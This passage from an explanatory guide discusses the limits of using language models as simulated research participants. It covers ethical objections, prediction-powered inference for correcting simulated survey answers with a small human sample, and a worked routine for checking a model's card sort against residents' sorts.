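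### Objections that better models would not remove

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants, including three commercial products. The claimed benefits were greater speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protection of participants from harm (six). They accept that technical progress may solve practical problems such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, but their main objections would remain even if the simulated answers were accurate.

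One objection to simulated participants is that they shift control to developers because, unlike people, they cannot refuse, withdraw, complain or report the researchers to a regulator. Agnew and colleagues are especially critical of simulating marginalised groups to make data more diverse, since people in those groups then lose a chance to influence the product.

The other objection concerns understanding. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a UX laboratory and nudges the mouse, and the computer records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't count this as a preference for the first design, because nothing shows that the alien has preferences or expresses them by clicking. When a human participant clicks, the researcher can reasonably assume that the participant's reasons are similar to those the researcher would have in the same situation. Agnew and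 colleagues think researchers can make this assumption about a language model only to a very limited extent.

The strength of the first objection depends on the study. A resident in a public consultation can change what the council builds, but someone paid for twelve minutes of card sorting usually has little influence. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise such shallow participation. The second objection matters less if a team only wants to predict behaviour, because it can test a prediction without knowing why the model made it. Neither reply helps when a team simulates people because they are hard to reach, since it has few real answers to test its predictions against.

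Agnew and colleagues do not rule out simulation entirely, but they would want the people being simulated to help set a project's agenda and monitor whether the model represents them properly.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't assume the model is right. Broska, Howes and van Loon applied it to simulated participants in 2025 and called the result a mixed subjects design, as Hullman and colleagues explain. A researcher puts a question to a small sample of people and has the model answer for each of them. This paired sample shows the model's average error. The model also answers for a much larger number of people from the same population, and the researcher corrects their average:

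estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the paired sample

Suppose the council wants to know what share of residents would report potholes through an app. The model simulates 10,000 residents, and 70% say yes. The council also asks 100 real residents. The model predicted that 71 of them would say yes, but 52 do. The model overestimated by 19 percentage points for this group, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 19 = 51%.

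This differs from the 52% the council would get from the 100 people alone because the model predicted a yes slightly more often for them (71%) than for the large sample (70%). The 100 people therefore probably included slightly too many who like apps, and the method adjusts for that. The adjustment helps only if the model can tell which residents are likely to say yes.

How much the council gains depends on how much the errors vary from person to person. Suppose half of all residents would say yes, the model also says yes half the time, and the two answers match for 80% of people. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the error is 0 for 80% of people, +1 for 10% and −1 for 10%, which is a variance of 0.2. The real answers have a variance of 0.25. The variance of each estimate, for which smaller is better, is then:

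100 people alone: 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025

100 people and 10,000 simulated answers: 0.25 / 10,000 + 0.2 / 100 = 0.002025

Getting the same precision without the model would take 0.25 / 0.002025 = 123 people, so the simulated answers add the equivalent of 23 people. If the answers match for only 60% of people, the variance of the errors rises to 0.4 and the combined data are only as precise as answers from 62 people, which is equivalent to discarding 38 of the 100 real answers. Adding the simulation improves precision only when agreement is above about 75%.

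*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by giving the simulated answers a weight, usually between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the method above. The best weight depends on the correlation between real and simulated answers. If the model's answers help little, the weight falls towards 0, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the people alone.

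Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple formula for the value of the data when there are many simulated answers and the method uses them well:

equivalent number of people = people asked / (1 − correlation²)

In the example, 80% agreement corresponds to a correlation of .6. With unlimited simulated answers, the data would be equivalent to a sample of 100 / 0.64 = 156 people, and with the 10,000 in the example they are equivalent to 155. At 60% agreement, the correlation is .2 and the data are equivalent to a sample of 104 people.

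### Why matching totals are not enough

In the table, 100 people again answer a question on which the population is split 50–50, and the model adds 10,000 simulated answers.

| Simulated yes | Same answer as the person | Worth without a weight | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 123 people | 155 people |
| 50% | 60% | 62 people | 104 people |
| 50% | 50% | 50 people | 100 people |
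| 70% | 80% | 154 people | 174 people |

The model that agrees with half the people gets the total exactly right, but it adds nothing because its answers for individuals are no better than coin tosses. The model that answers yes 70% of the time is the most useful of the four, although its total is badly wrong. It predicts a yes for everyone who would say yes and for 40% of those who would say no, so all its mistakes go in the same direction. The method uses the paired sample to estimate this consistent error and remove it.

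A simulation that reproduces last year's survey totals may therefore be no use in a mixed design, because its value there depends on how well it distinguishes one person from another. Models have been weak at this. The digital twins tested by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of .20 with the people they simulated, so adding even an unlimited number of them to a sample of 100 people would give only about as much precision as a sample of 104 people.

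Measured gains have been modest too. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska, Howes and van Loon combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. When Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, while conventional statistical models trained on survey data increased it by about 7% to 12%. WPP, an advertising group whose researchers reviewed 100 studies, mentions needing 20% to 30% fewer human participants in some settings. By Wei and Zhu's formula, that would require a correlation of about .45 to .55.

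Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method also requires the paired sample and the large one to come from the same population, and the model not to have trained on the paired answers. The council would therefore need realistic descriptions of 10,000 residents, perhaps from census data. If angry residents are more likely to reply to the survey, the corrected estimate will overrepresent them too. A correction that improves the overall figure can also make the figures for some groups worse. Tigre and Souto cite a case in which the correction increased the error for women by 58.5% while reducing it for white respondents by 44.7%.

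Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's errors would be just as satisfied using only those answers. For a council with 100 replies and a model that adds the equivalent of four more, the answer is probably yes. Adding simulated answers helps more in a large survey or experiment, where each extra participant is expensive. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents free software that does the calculations for experiments.

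### Checking a simulated card sort

This correction does little for a card sort. Each entry in a similarity matrix is the share of residents who put two cards together, but a model that returns one grouping gives the same answer for everyone. If it joins two cards that 60% of residents join, its estimate is 100%, which is 40 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 40 points gives the residents' own 60%, so the simulated answer has no effect on the result. Simulating each resident's sort separately could help in principle, but GPT-4o's individual sorts were barely better than chance.

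A team can still use a small human sample to check the model's grouping. The following routine combines the measures that worked best in the earlier comparisons:

1. Ask the model for a single grouping at least five times, with the cards in a different order each time. Check that every card appears once, and save the results before anyone sees the human data, so that nobody can adjust the prompt to fit.
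2. Have about 20 people from the real audience sort all the cards in an open sort.
3. Divide these people at random into two halves, cluster each half in the same way, and calculate the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two groupings. Repeat this 1,000 times to get the human ceiling and its range.
4. Calculate the ARI between each of the model's groupings and the same halves, not the full sample, which would favour the model.
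5. List the cards that would have to move to turn the model's grouping into the full sample's, and look up each of them in the human similarity matrix.

Suppose the council does this with 40 cards. The two halves have an average ARI of .55, with 90% of the splits between .38 and .72. The model's groupings average .33, so the model is a poorer guide to these ten residents than ten other residents would be. If the halves had averaged only .2, the council would have needed more residents before it could judge any model fairly.

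Twelve cards would have to move. Three of them show why the council should look at the cards as well as the score.

| Card | Model's placement | Residents' placement |
|---|---|---|
| Garden waste permit | With parking permits in all five runs | 19 of 20 put it with bin collection |
| School bus pass | With transport in all five runs | 10 put it with transport, 10 with schools |
| Noise complaint | With potholes in two runs, elsewhere in three | 17 of 20 put it with problems with neighbours |

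The model probably grouped the garden waste card by the word "permit", so the council should follow its residents' grouping instead. The school bus pass needs a link from both menus because residents disagreed about where it belonged, although the model placed it consistently. The model's answer for the noise complaint kept changing even though residents largely agreed, so relying on repeated runs alone would have led the council to investigate the wrong card.

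If most of the 12 cards belong to one or two faulty groups, the council can repair those groups and run a tree test on the menu. If the cards are scattered across the menu, the council should drop the model's grouping and work from the residents' sorts.

A good result would apply only to this study. Tigre and Souto's checks are specific to a type of question, model version, prompt, population and time. In the 28 repeated card sorts, accuracy varied much more between card sets than between models, so a prompt that works for cards about parking and bins may fail for cards about social care.

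The 20 residents have already given the council a usable human result, so the routine is hardly worth running for a single card sort. It suits teams that run many, because their unpublished past studies can serve as the human sample without further recruiting. An agency with ten old card sorts could run its prompt on all of them in an afternoon. If the model fell well below the human ceiling in half of them, the agency would have little reason to rely on it for the next client.
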